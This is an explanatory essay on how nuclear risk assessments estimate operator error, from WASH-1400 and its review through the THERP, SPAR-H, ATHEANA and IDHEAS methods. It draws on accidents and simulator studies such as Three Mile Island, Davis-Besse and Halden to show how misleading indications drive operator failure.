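
Lewis and colleagues objected to calling Browns Ferry a "near miss" without first asking which parts of it were due to chance. A meteorite that lands a hundred yards away is a near miss because it could as easily have landed elsewhere, but the hundreds of cars that pass within five feet of a driver on a two-way street are not, because their drivers are steering them. The group found few random elements in the fire and declined to say whether the estimate of one in 300 was about right.

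A similar objection applies to WASH-1400's error rates for operators after a pipe break, although the group did not raise it. These rates, like the valve calculation, depend mainly on time, so an operator with good instruments and one with a stuck gauge have the same basic rate. But the stuck gauge is a specific reason to fail, and an analyst who knew about it would not treat the failure as a matter of chance.

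### Too little credit for improvisation

The Lewis group saw people more favourably in the same fire, because the staff had saved the reactor by improvising. The group thought that WASH-1400 generally gave no credit for this ability to adapt, and called the omission a major source of conservatism, meaning that it made the estimated risk too high. The group said the study had "quite likely" underrated the ability of operators and other employees to control some accidents.

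The omission is easy to explain, because an analyst drawing an event tree has to decide in advance what the operators might do, and improvisation consists of actions that nobody planned. If the tree has no branch for cooling the reactor with a pump meant for something else, the analyst has in effect assumed that the operators will never think of it.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that operators might make matters much better or much worse during an accident, in ways that were intrinsically hard to analyse. They suspected that WASH-1400 had overlooked some accidents in which human error had important consequences, and they saw no easy way to balance these against the operator rescues it had also left out.

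A hypothetical example shows why the balance between rescue and interference is so uncertain. Suppose an automatic system fails in one emergency out of 100 and the crew improvises a rescue in half of those cases, preventing five accidents per 1,000 emergencies. If the same crew interferes disastrously with a working system once in 200 emergencies, it causes about five accidents per 1,000, and the plant is no safer than it would be without the crew. Even rare interference can cancel the benefit of frequent rescues because the system works in nearly all emergencies.

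The evidence for giving operators more credit was weak. The group admitted that it had no quantitative basis for its view, and Browns Ferry was one accident with a good outcome. A single success is little evidence of a low failure rate, because even a crew that failed nine times out of ten would sometimes succeed. The group's own warning about near misses also applies to Browns Ferry, since nobody had worked out how easily the rescue might have failed.

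The group's description of the weaknesses in the human data was better supported. Reactors had not been running long enough to supply many cases, and nobody had been strongly motivated to collect certain kinds of data. The analysts had used expert opinion where data were missing or an event tree was too hard to draw in enough detail.

Timing was another problem, because an operator may have only a few minutes in which an action will work, but a simple tree records only whether the operator acts. The right action taken too late has to count as either a success or a failure. The analyst also needs to know how long operators take, as well as how often they make mistakes. Lewis and colleagues thought analysts could build such time limits into the method, though with difficulty.

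Some reviewers had objected to WASH-1400's use of human error data from outside the nuclear industry, but the group thought that experience with other complex systems run by well-trained people was entirely relevant. The specialists it consulted seemed to agree that the human error estimates were well done, given the poor data, and the group knew of no specific way the analysts could have improved their method. However, it also noted that nobody had substantively reviewed this part of the study. It could not tell whether the human error figures were as accurate as WASH-1400 claimed its overall results were, and it recommended that the Commission look systematically at the need for better data.

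### Did WASH-1400 treat operators as independent?

Neither the Lewis group, in its section on human factors, nor Erdmann and colleagues, in their critique, accused WASH-1400 of multiplying in operators' failure probabilities as if operators were independent safety devices, although a common account says that it did so and that reviewers condemned it. The Lewis group's complaints about independence concerned common-cause failures in general, and its clearest examples were control rods and earthquakes. The group found so few comments on human factors that any critic who did make the charge in the 1970s cannot have attracted much notice.

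The account fits better with arguments that became well known later. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that failures in complex, tightly connected systems interact in ways that neither designers nor operators can foresee. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software and system safety, criticised risk analysts in *Safeware* (1995) for assuming that failures are independent when they may have a common cause. Both arguments are general, and it is unclear who first used them to criticise WASH-1400's treatment of operators.

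The text of WASH-1400 supports part of the charge. But its analysts raised operators' everyday error rates to account for the stress of an accident, and they treated many of the errors one person might make as linked. So it is wrong to say that they treated the operator's performance as independent of the accident.

But they had no separate basic rate for operators whose automatic systems had also failed. Using the same rate whether or not those systems had failed assumes that, once the pipe has broken, their failure doesn't change the operator's chance of failing. Statisticians call this conditional independence. It is a weaker assumption than full independence, but it can still be badly wrong, as the stuck flow sensor shows. The criticism is also fair in the valve-switch example, where the analysts multiplied the three colleagues' failure probabilities.

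This criticism is compatible with the Lewis group's view that WASH-1400 gave operators too little credit. The study may have overestimated operators who had to carry out a set task within minutes of an automatic system failing, and underestimated crews that had several hours to find another way to cool the reactor.

### What the Commission withdrew

When WASH-1400 came out in 1975, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a press release in which it praised the study as realistic and soundly based, and claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than non-nuclear human activities. On January 18, 1979, four months after the Lewis group reported, the Commission accepted the group's findings and withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the Executive Summary. It agreed that the peer review had been inadequate and said it no longer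 regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. But it also supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in its decisions, as the Lewis group had recommended.

A few days later, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* told American television viewers that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had withdrawn its endorsement of WASH-1400, the 1975 report. In answer to a letter dated January 23, the Commission wrote that it had not withdrawn its support for WASH-1400 but had accepted the Lewis Report. Strictly speaking, the Commission was right, since it had withdrawn its endorsement of only the summary. But the broadcast was not far wrong, because the Commission had also called the study's main result unreliable.

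The practical effect on existing decisions was small. Staff of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission had searched their files in late 1978 and found many mentions of WASH-1400 but few cases in which it had substantively affected licensing. They thought three needed another look: the application for the Clinch River reactor, a report on accidents in which a reactor fails to shut down, and an assessment of how reliable plants' direct-current power supplies were. They acknowledged that the study might have influenced opinions in ways that documents would not show, and that some people blamed it for faulty decisions.

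The Commission did not mention operators in its statement, only in the accompanying orders to staff, which Chilk (1979) set out on its behalf in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*. The staff were to review how risk assessments dealt with human factors, and the Commission would consider changing its research programme to get better data, including data on human behaviour.

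Until the staff had worked out detailed procedures, they could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision, but they could use them to compare designs if they took the Lewis group's criticisms into account. Such comparisons are sensible when both designs depend on operators to the same extent, because an error in the operator's failure rate affects both designs. They are much less reliable when one design relies on an automatic system and the other on a person, because the error then affects only one of them. The accident at Three Mile Island happened in March 1979, about three months before the staff's June 30 deadline for submitting the procedures.

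## How do analysts calculate an operator's failure probability today?

Analysts now choose among several methods for estimating human error, many of which borrow from THERP, the method Rasmussen's team used. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) expanded the human error analysis in WASH-1400 into a general manual with tables of error rates. Swain and Guttmann thought the rates were good enough for comparing designs or procedures within one plant, but only for rough comparisons between plants. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) then explained how to use the handbook's methods in a full risk assessment.

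### A THERP calculation

As in WASH-1400, an analyst using THERP first breaks a task into small steps. The handbook's tables give a nominal error probability for each step, before any adjustment for the situation. The analyst multiplies this probability by performance-shaping factors such as stress, then adjusts for recovery (the chance that someone notices the error in time to correct it) and finally for dependence.

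Westinghouse used the method in the 1990s for the AP600, a reactor it was designing. Rempe and Blackman (1995), in *Transmittal of Information Discussing AP600 Level 2 Human Actions*, reviewed the calculations for the US regulator and reproduced some of them in full. In one, an operator must respond to alarms, choose the right controls and close some valves, while a senior reactor operator checks the work. The calculation multiplies each nominal rate by five to account for performance-shaping factors.

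| Error | Nominal rate | Adjusted rate | Senior operator misses it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator does not respond to the alarms | 0.0016 | 0.008 | 0.1 | 0.0008 |
| Operator chooses the wrong control | 0.0026 | 0.013 | 0.1 | 0.0013 |
| Operator leaves out the step of closing the valves | 0.0076 | 0.038 | 0.1 | 0.0038 |
| **Task fails** | | | | **0.0059** |

The task fails about once in 170 attempts. Without the senior operator it would fail ten times as often, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that this person catches nine errors out of ten. The calculation also assumes that the two people err independently.

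### Five levels of dependence

THERP has five levels of dependence, from none to complete. In the formulas below, N is the probability of an error considered alone, and each formula gives the probability of that error when the previous action has failed.

| Level | Formula | N = 0.01 | N = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
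| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three formulas in the middle are weighted averages of the two extremes. Low dependence amounts to assuming that one time in 20 the earlier failure makes the next error certain, and that the other 19 times it makes no difference:

1/20 × 1 + 19/20 × N = (1 + 19N)/20

For moderate dependence the earlier failure is decisive one time in seven, and for high dependence one time in two.

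Under THERP's low dependence level, the chance of a second error after a first is at least 5%, however reliable the worker is. This removes an oddity in WASH-1400's geometric-mean rule, which treated rare errors as less strongly linked than common ones.

The analyst chooses which level's formula to use by judgment. That choice can matter more than the error rate. When N is 0.01, moving from zero to low dependence multiplies the result by six. None of the five levels covers cases where one error makes another less likely, such as when someone who has failed to start one pump takes more care with the next.

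### The AP600 review

Harold Blackman, who did the recalculations for the AP600 review, thought Westinghouse had given its operators too much credit for catching mistakes. Westinghouse based the number of chances to recover from an error mainly on the time available. With enough time, a shift technical adviser and a senior reactor operator could each correct the error, and with more than an hour to spare, Westinghouse added a third chance that it called "slack time". Blackman had never seen a risk assessment with so many recoveries. The AP600 did not yet have a control room or written procedures, and the handbook figure Westinghouse used for these checks was meant for normal operation.

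Westinghouse had also left out diagnosis, or figuring out what is wrong. It argued that operators only had to detect a problem and act, because its plants used symptom-based procedures, which tell operators how to respond to the readings they see. Blackman objected that this treated the operator as "more of an autotron than a thinking human being". He said experience showed that operators diagnosed anyway, and skipped ahead in the procedures when they thought they knew what had happened.

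He recalculated the failure probabilities with fewer recoveries and more dependence, and for two actions he also built a new model that included diagnosis:

| Action | Westinghouse's assumptions | Revised checks, no diagnosis | New model with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the valves, as above | 0.0059 | 0.0075 | 0.030 |
| Another response to alarms | 0.0024 | 0.0083 | 0.027 |

The new model raised the failure probability fivefold for one action and elevenfold for the other. It is tempting to conclude that diagnosis is the hardest part of the job, but most of the increase came from the checker. In the valve task, failures of diagnosis that nobody corrected contributed only about 0.004 of the 0.030. Blackman had also changed the senior operator from an independent checker to a highly dependent one. The chance that this person would miss an omitted step therefore rose from 0.1 to

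(1 + 0.038)/2 = 0.52

If Blackman had added diagnosis and left the checker's failure probability at 0.1, the total would have been about 0.009. In the other action, diagnosis contributed 0.0005 of the 0.027. For that action, only about 3% of errors got past Westinghouse's three recoveries combined, whereas about half got past Blackman's single checker.

So the review is mainly evidence that the result depends on how much the analyst trusts a second person. Blackman had no observations of AP600 crews to show that his figures were closer to the truth. He also had not run the figures through the complete risk assessment, so he did not know whether they would change the estimate of the plant's risk. Joy Rempe, who forwarded his work to the regulator, recommended calculations to find out.

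### SPAR-H and its multipliers

SPAR-H, a shorter method that Blackman helped to develop at the same Idaho laboratory, includes diagnosis by default. In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) told analysts to give a reason whenever they left it out. In that guidance, "diagnosis" covers all of the operator's thinking, from interpreting a complicated set of readings to simply deciding to act.

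The analyst starts with a nominal error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Boring and Blackman explained that the action figure comes from error rates for simple acts such as pressing a button or turning a dial. The analyst then considers eight performance-shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, displays and controls, fitness for duty, and how the organisation plans and supervises work. Each factor has a few levels, each with a multiplier.

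Take the operator who has to notice a loss of cooling flow and start the backup pump by hand. The method's worksheets have a multiplier of 2 for high stress and 10 for a poor display. If the flow gauge is hard to read but the pump switch is well designed, the display affects only the diagnosis:

Diagnosis: 0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.2

Action: 0.001 × 2 = 0.002

The two probabilities add up to about 0.2. Strictly, the analyst should subtract their product, which is tiny here. Under nominal conditions the total would be 0.011, so stress and a bad gauge have raised the operator's failure probability from about one in 90 to one in five.

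A misleading display has a multiplier of 50. With high stress, the diagnosis figure becomes 0.01 × 2 × 50 = 1, or certain failure. Extreme stress, with a multiplier of 5, would give 2.5, which is impossible for a probability. Whaley and colleagues give a correction for such cases, in which N is the nominal rate and M is the product of the multipliers:

N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

For extreme stress and a misleading display, M is 250 and the corrected probability is 0.72. An analyst who corrects only results above 1 will therefore get a lower failure probability for extreme stress (0.72) than for high stress (1). Using the formula in both cases gives 0.72 for extreme stress and 0.50 for high stress, so the probability rises with stress, as it should.

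Multiplying the factors also makes it easy to count the same problem more than once. A confusing gauge can make a task more complex, use up time and cause stress, so an analyst who adjusts for all three may be raising the failure probability three times because of one gauge. Whaley and colleagues advised adjusting several factors only when each one separately affects performance.

SPAR-H uses THERP's five levels of dependence, but analysts usually apply them to human failure events, each of which is the failure of a whole task. THERP analysts apply them to small steps within a task, such as two turns of a switch, and assume the steps are dependent unless they can justify independence. Whaley and colleagues thought independence was more likely between whole-task failures and asked SPAR-H analysts to justify dependence instead.

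They reasoned that whole tasks are linked mainly by a mistaken belief that persists from one task to the next. A crew that thinks the reactor has plenty of water may shut off one pump and later decline to start another. The link weakens if the crew gets information that corrects the belief, and a successful task between two failures may be a sign that this has happened. But a mistaken belief is hard to see in a list of failures, so an analyst who has to find a reason for dependence may miss one that exists.

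### Looking for conditions that cause errors

Analysts using THERP or SPAR-H usually start with an action the operator should take and estimate how likely the operator is to fail at it. In *A Technique for Human Error Analysis (ATHEANA)*, published in 1996, Cooper, Ramey-Smith and colleagues described a method in which analysts instead look for situations that would lead a competent operator to do the wrong thing. They called such a situation an error-forcing context. It combines a plant condition, such as a false reading, with human factors such as poor training or an unclear procedure.

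The probability of the error then depends largely on how often these contexts arise:

P(error) = sum over contexts of P(context) × P(error in that context)

An ordinary analysis might average a false reading that occurs once in 1,000 emergencies into a multiplier for display quality, whereas ATHEANA gives it a separate term in the sum, with a high error probability.

Cooper and colleagues tried the method on an existing risk assessment of the Surry plant in Virginia, one of the two plants that WASH-1400 had studied. They chose an accident in which a small leak drains water from the reactor while high-pressure pumps replace it. Surry's assessment included only errors of omission, so the team looked for ways in which operators might disable pumps that were working properly.

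The team found an opportunity for operator error in the plant's procedures, which allow operators to stop the pumps once certain conditions hold. If a relief valve sticks open, the water-level reading can be wrong, and the operators may wrongly believe that the conditions have been met. The team estimated the probability of this error as 0.00075 and the resulting frequency of core damage as 0.000015 per reactor-year, or about once in 67,000 reactor-years. That is almost a third of WASH-1400's estimate for core melts from all causes, and the existing assessment did not include this error. Since the team picked the case to show that the method could work, it is not evidence that such errors are common.

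A crash outside the nuclear industry shows the same combination of a physical problem and a misunderstanding. *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) describes the Air Florida flight that hit a bridge in Washington, D.C., in 1982. Ice on the aircraft reduced its lift, and ice on a pressure probe made the engines' thrust appear higher than it was. The first officer pointed out the odd readings, but the captain continued the takeoff and then did not increase thrust enough to save the aircraft. Experienced pilots recovered in simulations of the flight, so the crew could still have succeeded, but the icing had also made them less likely to realise that they needed to act.

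ATHEANA depends on analysts thinking of the right contexts. They can find some by searching procedures and past accidents, but the sum omits any context they don't think of. The Lewis group had the same worry about accidents missing from WASH-1400's event trees.

### The Commission's current methods

By 2006 there were so many competing methods that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its staff either to propose a single one or to explain which to use when. The staff developed a single model, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), and built a family of methods on it. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes the method the staff use to judge how serious an incident or a fault at a plant was.

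An analyst using IDHEAS-ECA identifies the critical tasks in an action and considers five ways each can go wrong. People may fail to detect information, understand it, decide what to do, carry out the decision, or coordinate with other teams. The analyst also estimates the chance that the crew will run out of time.

The method mostly adds the effects of adverse conditions, whereas SPAR-H multiplies them. If one condition doubles the error rate and another multiplies it by ten, SPAR-H's approach gives a factor of 20, while adding the increases to the baseline gives 1 + 1 + 9 = 11. The difference grows quickly as conditions get worse. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine the technical basis for the formula.

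The staff also replaced the old way of choosing a level of dependence. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) ask analysts to work out how one human failure changes the circumstances of the next. An earlier mistake may leave less time, create extra work or damage equipment that the crew needs later. The same wrong idea or faulty procedure may affect both actions, or both may need the same people, tools, water or electricity.

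The analyst first checks whether the two failures are related through systems, location, people, timing or procedures. If they are unrelated, the later failure keeps its original probability. If the earlier failure makes the later one certain, the later failure's probability becomes 1. For cases in between, the analyst can make a quick estimate or recalculate the later failure's probability under the changed conditions.

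For the quick estimate, the analyst lists the possible links, crosses out those that do not apply and gives each remaining link a probability of causing failure. Suppose the later error has a probability of 0.01 alone and there is one link with an invented value of 0.05. The action succeeds only if neither causes a failure, so the probability of failure is

1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.0595

This is exactly THERP's result for low dependence. The formulas are the same whenever the link has a value of 1/20, and values of 1/7 and 1/2 would reproduce moderate and high dependence. But the analyst must now name the link behind the number. A reviewer can then dispute that link, and the plant may be able to remove it, for instance by assigning another person to the later task.

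In IDHEAS-DEP, an earlier failure can raise the probability of a later one, but an earlier success cannot lower it. If a relevant success occurs between two failures, the analyst normally doesn't adjust for dependence.

### How low can a combined figure go?

Even cautious error rates become tiny when an analyst multiplies several of them. Grobbelaar, Hirt and colleagues (2014), in *Human Reliability Dependency Analysis and Model Integration Process*, gave an example with three human errors whose separate probabilities were 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.01. If the errors are independent, all three happen together once in 100 million times. With high dependence for the second error and low dependence for the third, the joint probability is

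0.01 × 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.0003

which is 30,000 times higher.

A mistake of this size can remove an accident from the results. Risk assessment software discards combinations of failures whose probability falls below a chosen threshold, and may do so before anyone has corrected for dependence. Analysts therefore set human error probabilities to 1 or another high value while the software searches for combinations, then enter realistic values. Grobbelaar and colleagues found 1,292 combinations of human errors in one plant model and 24,331 in a larger one. Because there are so many, analysts use software to apply standard rules for dependence and examine the most important combinations closely themselves.

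Another safeguard is a minimum joint probability. The Commission's 2005 guide to good practice suggested that the combined probability of all the human errors in one accident sequence should not be below about one in 100,000 unless the analyst could justify a lower value. WASH-1400 had used the same minimum when multiplying error probabilities together. The process industries use cruder caps on how much risk reduction an analyst can credit to an operator.

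The usual argument for a floor is based on the rate of fatal heart attacks, which Whaley and colleagues put at about one in a million per hour for men in their forties. An analyst who gives an operator a one-in-a-million chance of error during an hour's work is therefore claiming that the operator is about as likely to die of a heart attack as to make a mistake. Many other unlikely events could also stop the operator from acting, and a calculation that leaves them all out can't support such a low figure. The suggested floor in SPAR-H is therefore one in 100,000 for a single error.

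The argument is weaker for a whole crew, because the others can carry on if one person collapses, although they may be badly distracted. The stronger reason for a joint minimum is that analysts may have missed a link between the errors. Presley, Parry and colleagues pointed out in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (2016) that methods for assessing dependence vary widely in quality, and that most leave out influences such as a poor safety culture. A minimum keeps doubtful combinations of errors in the results, where a reviewer can see them.

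But Presley and colleagues also showed how a floor can inflate the total. Suppose two accident sequences each involve three human errors, and the analyst raises the joint probability of each set to a floor of one in 100,000. The software adds them and gets two in 100,000. But if the floor is there because a crew member might have a heart attack, the same heart attack would cause both sets of errors, and the total should be one in 100,000. A model with thousands of combinations could count the same heart attack many times.

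A floor also hides differences between good and bad defences. A sequence with five chances to correct a mistake may end up with the same probability as one with two, so a plant gets no credit for adding the other three. The floor doesn't show what to fix, and in some models it makes the calculation much slower.

Grobbelaar and colleagues considered a floor generally unnecessary once analysts had studied dependence in detail. But such a study corrects only for the links the analysts have found, so there is still some case for a floor. Whaley and colleagues took a middle position after talking to the 2005 guide's writers, who had meant the figure mainly as a way to make analysts consider dependence and were willing to accept lower values with a good justification. Many users had nevertheless treated the figure as an absolute limit.

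### When the system misleads the operator

These rules mostly link one human error to another. Whaley and colleagues define dependence broadly enough to include an equipment failure that makes a human error more likely. But the questions SPAR-H analysts use to choose a dependence level are about pairs of human actions, such as whether the same crew performs both and whether they are close together in time. IDHEAS-DEP covers only pairs of human failures. A floor for joint human error probabilities has no effect when a single operator backs up a machine, because the calculation contains only one human error.

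Analysts can include a failed system's effect on the operator through performance-shaping factors. SPAR-H's level for misleading displays explicitly covers faulty instruments, and an analyst using ATHEANA would look for the system failures that produce false readings. But an event tree often has a single branch for "system fails", with one error probability for the operator, so the analyst has to notice that the branch contains different kinds of failure.

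Suppose a protective system fails once in 1,000 demands, and an operator is supposed to step in when it does. In 90% of these failures the displays are correct, and the operator errs with probability 0.01. In the other 10% the failure also produces misleading indications, and the operator errs with probability 0.5. (These match SPAR-H's nominal rate for diagnosis and the same rate multiplied by 50.) The probability that the operator fails, given that the system has failed, is

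0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

and both fail on 5.9 demands in 100,000. An analyst who used 0.01 for every failure would get one in 100,000. Misleading failures are only a tenth of the system's failures, but they account for 85% of the cases in which the operator fails too.

Now suppose engineers improve the system by removing every failure that is easy to see. It then fails once in 10,000 demands, a tenfold improvement, but every remaining failure misleads the operator. Both barriers fail on

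0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005

or five demands in 100,000. The improvement has removed only 15% of the accidents. Multiplying the new system failure rate by 0.01 would give one in a million, which is 50 times too low.

If the engineers had removed the misleading failures instead, the system itself would hardly have looked better, but the accidents would have fallen by 85%:

| Version of the system | System fails, per 100,000 demands | Operator fails, given system failure | Both fail, per 100,000 demands | Estimate using 0.01 |
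|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 0.059 | 5.9 | 1 |
| Without the easily seen failures | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Without the misleading failures | 90 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The operator is equally skilled in all three versions. Before the changes, an analyst could have approximated the link between system and operator with THERP's low dependence, which gives 0.06. Once the easily seen failures are gone, the right level is high dependence, which gives 0.505. So an analyst who updates the system's failure rate after an improvement but keeps the operator's old figure can be badly wrong, even if that figure was correct before the improvement.

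Engineers are likely to create this problem unintentionally, because failures that are easy to see are also the easiest to find and fix. Each repair makes the system more reliable but increases the share of remaining failures that an operator would also miss.

The share of misleading failures is hard to estimate. In this example they occur once in 10,000 demands, so a plant could run for years without recording one. Yet the operator's conditional failure probability would be 0.015 if they made up 1% of the original system's failures, and 0.157 if they made up 30%. Event trees can also omit them. Presley and colleagues noted that risk assessments usually treat a component as either working or completely failed, so a valve that sticks half closed, and may give confusing readings, has no branch of its own.

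Better data on people would solve only part of this problem. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgment among the field's main limitations. In one simulator study, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its partners compared predictions with the performance of real crews. Such studies can help estimate how often operators err when their instruments are wrong. But the researchers choose which faults to simulate, so the results can't show how often a failing system will mislead its operator. Analysts have to get that figure from the engineers who study how the equipment fails.

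## Do operators fail more often when the system is failing?

Operators fail much more often in some kinds of system failure than in others, and the worst kinds are those that also give them false information. A fault can corrupt a reading, as the stuck flow sensor did in the pump example. It can also use up the time in which an action would still help, set off so many alarms that people miss the important one, or frighten them. Sometimes the fault and the operator's mistake have the same origin, such as a maintenance department that leaves a valve leaking for so long that operators get used to the warning signs. (Operators can also lose attention simply because a machine rarely fails, which is mainly a problem for people who supervise automation.)

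These problems need different remedies. A second sensor protects against a false reading but does little to help a frightened operator. Real accidents tend to combine several of these problems, and Three Mile Island combined nearly all of them.

### One stuck valve at Three Mile Island

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was running at nearly full power at 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, when the pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped. The steam generators used hot water from the reactor to boil this separate supply of water, and the steam drove the turbine. Without that supply, they removed less heat from the reactor, and the pressure in it rose. Within seconds a relief valve opened and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water escaped through it.

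A light in the control room went out when the control system cut the power that held the valve open. The light showed only the command sent to the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

The crew had another problem at the same time. Backup pumps for the steam generators had started automatically, but someone had left two valves in their pipes closed, apparently after a test two days earlier. An operator found and opened these valves after eight minutes. The delay itself did little damage, but it took up attention that the crew needed elsewhere.

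About two minutes into the accident, the low pressure triggered emergency pumps that forced water into the reactor. The operators had no gauge for the reactor's water level. They judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the pressure steady and normally holds both water and steam. The stuck valve was at the top of this tank. As the pressure dropped, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the tank. The gauge correctly showed the tank's level rising while the reactor was losing water, so a high reading no longer meant that the reactor was full.

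The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, because a surge in pressure could damage the pipes if there was no cushion of steam to absorb it. Less than five minutes into the accident, they shut off one of the two emergency pumps that were running and cut back the flow from the other. The stuck valve that had drained the cooling water had also given them a reason to stop replacing it.

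The pipe leading from the relief valve was hot, which should have been a clue. But a valve there had been leaking before the accident, so the operators were used to high temperatures. Nobody closed the backup valve that stopped the leak until two hours and 22 minutes after the accident began, and about half the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running.

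At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency pumps worked, but operators turned them down because of how the stuck relief valve had affected a gauge. An analyst who multiplied the probability of the valve sticking by the probability of the pumps failing would have missed this link, because the second number would have come from records of pumps that did not start or broke down. Analysts using ATHEANA, a method introduced 17 years after the accident, would call the situation the operators faced an error-forcing context.

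### The same valve at Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, on September 24, 1977, a crew at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced almost the same accident. The reactor, also made by Babcock & Wilcox, lost feedwater, its relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut off the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes they realised the valve was open, closed the backup valve and brought the plant under control without damage.

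The Davis-Besse crew found the leak about two hours sooner than the crew at Three Mile Island, and its reactor was also easier to save. The plant had just started up and was at 9% of full power, so its fuel gave off little heat after shutdown. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned in a February 1978 memo that the same events at full power could well have uncovered the core. The company had not sent its customers new instructions before the Three Mile Island accident.

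Both crews wrongly cut the emergency cooling early on, and for the same reason. If each crew had an independent one-in-100 chance of making this mistake, both would make it in one of 10,000 such pairs of events. It is much more likely that any crew with that training and that gauge would have been strongly inclined to make it. The crews' chances of recovering from the mistake are harder to compare, because the Davis-Besse crew had much more time.

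### Too many alarms

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded them fell more than two hours behind.

A common industry guideline defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. Floods happen because one failure disturbs other parts of the plant, each with its own alarms. More serious failures therefore set off more alarms, and a routine test with a single alarm is weak evidence of how well an operator would do in a flood.

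Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994, a valve had closed although the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up behind it for hours. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. An operator who needed five seconds to read and understand each one would have got through fewer than half of them. As at Three Mile Island, a false indication and an alarm flood occurred together, so neither accident shows how much harm the flood did by itself.

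### The same accident with good and bad readings

Experimenters can separate some of these causes by giving crews the same accident with and without a complication. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and organisations from other countries did this at a reactor simulator in Halden, Norway, and reported the results in the NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014). Fourteen licensed crews took part, without knowing in advance which accidents they would face.

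In one accident, a tube broke inside a steam generator and leaked reactor water. Crews had to identify and isolate the damaged generator. Radiation readings normally reveal the leak, but in the complicated version a steam pipe broke at the same time and the readings failed. The other accident was a loss of all feedwater. The researchers set time limits for most tasks, and the table shows how many crews missed them.

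| Task | Crews that failed, plain version | Crews that failed, complicated version | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the steam generator with the broken tube | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 | Steam pipe also breaks, radiation readings fail |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Two of three level gauges read too high |
| Close off a leaking relief valve within five minutes | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 | Indicator shows the valve as closed |

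(A simulator problem reduced the number of crews in the feedwater results to ten.)

The relief valve task is the cleanest comparison, and it closely resembles Three Mile Island. Every crew had a valve that had not closed fully. The indicator correctly showed it open for seven crews and wrongly showed it closed for the other seven. All seven crews with the wrong indication failed, and none of the others did. If the indicator had made no difference, the chance of all seven failures falling in that group would have been one in 3,432. But the result depends on the five-minute limit. Clearer signs of a leak would have appeared later, so these failures do not show that the crews would have lost a real plant.

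The feedwater accident shows how a false reading can make a good procedure useless. The procedure told crews to start "bleed and feed" when the level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%. In bleed and feed, crews let hot water out of the reactor through relief valves and pump in cold water. Two of the gauges stayed above 12% however little water was left, so a crew that waited for the condition would never have started.

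Three crews still started in time, but two did so by accident, because their earlier actions had raised the reactor pressure enough to meet a different condition in the procedure. Only one crew worked out in time that the gauges were wrong, and it had longer because it was slow at another step. Two more crews suspected the gauges but kept trying to restore the normal water supply, which the researchers had made impossible. Since every crew had both the false gauges and this distracting task, the researchers could not tell which did more harm. They had also left one operator out of the usual team, which added to everyone's workload.

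Stress seems to have mattered less. Once the crews had identified the broken tube, they had to cool the reactor and then lower its pressure. In the plain version, one of 14 crews failed to cool it quickly enough and one failed to lower the pressure properly. In the complicated version, every crew cooled it quickly enough, but two failed to lower the pressure properly. In the feedwater accident, the researchers saw signs of stress in both successful and unsuccessful crews. WASH-1400 had raised its error rates mainly because of stress, but these results suggest that false information is a bigger problem. They are weak evidence about fear, though, because nobody in a simulator is in danger.

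A smaller American experiment shows that a false reading does not always mislead crews. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) tested four crews at a plant's training simulator. All normal feedwater was lost, and one backup pump appeared to be delivering its full flow although an open valve was diverting the water. All four crews started bleed and feed within 18 minutes, well within the 45-minute limit. They had an advantage over the Halden crews, because their steam generator gauges worked and showed the levels falling.

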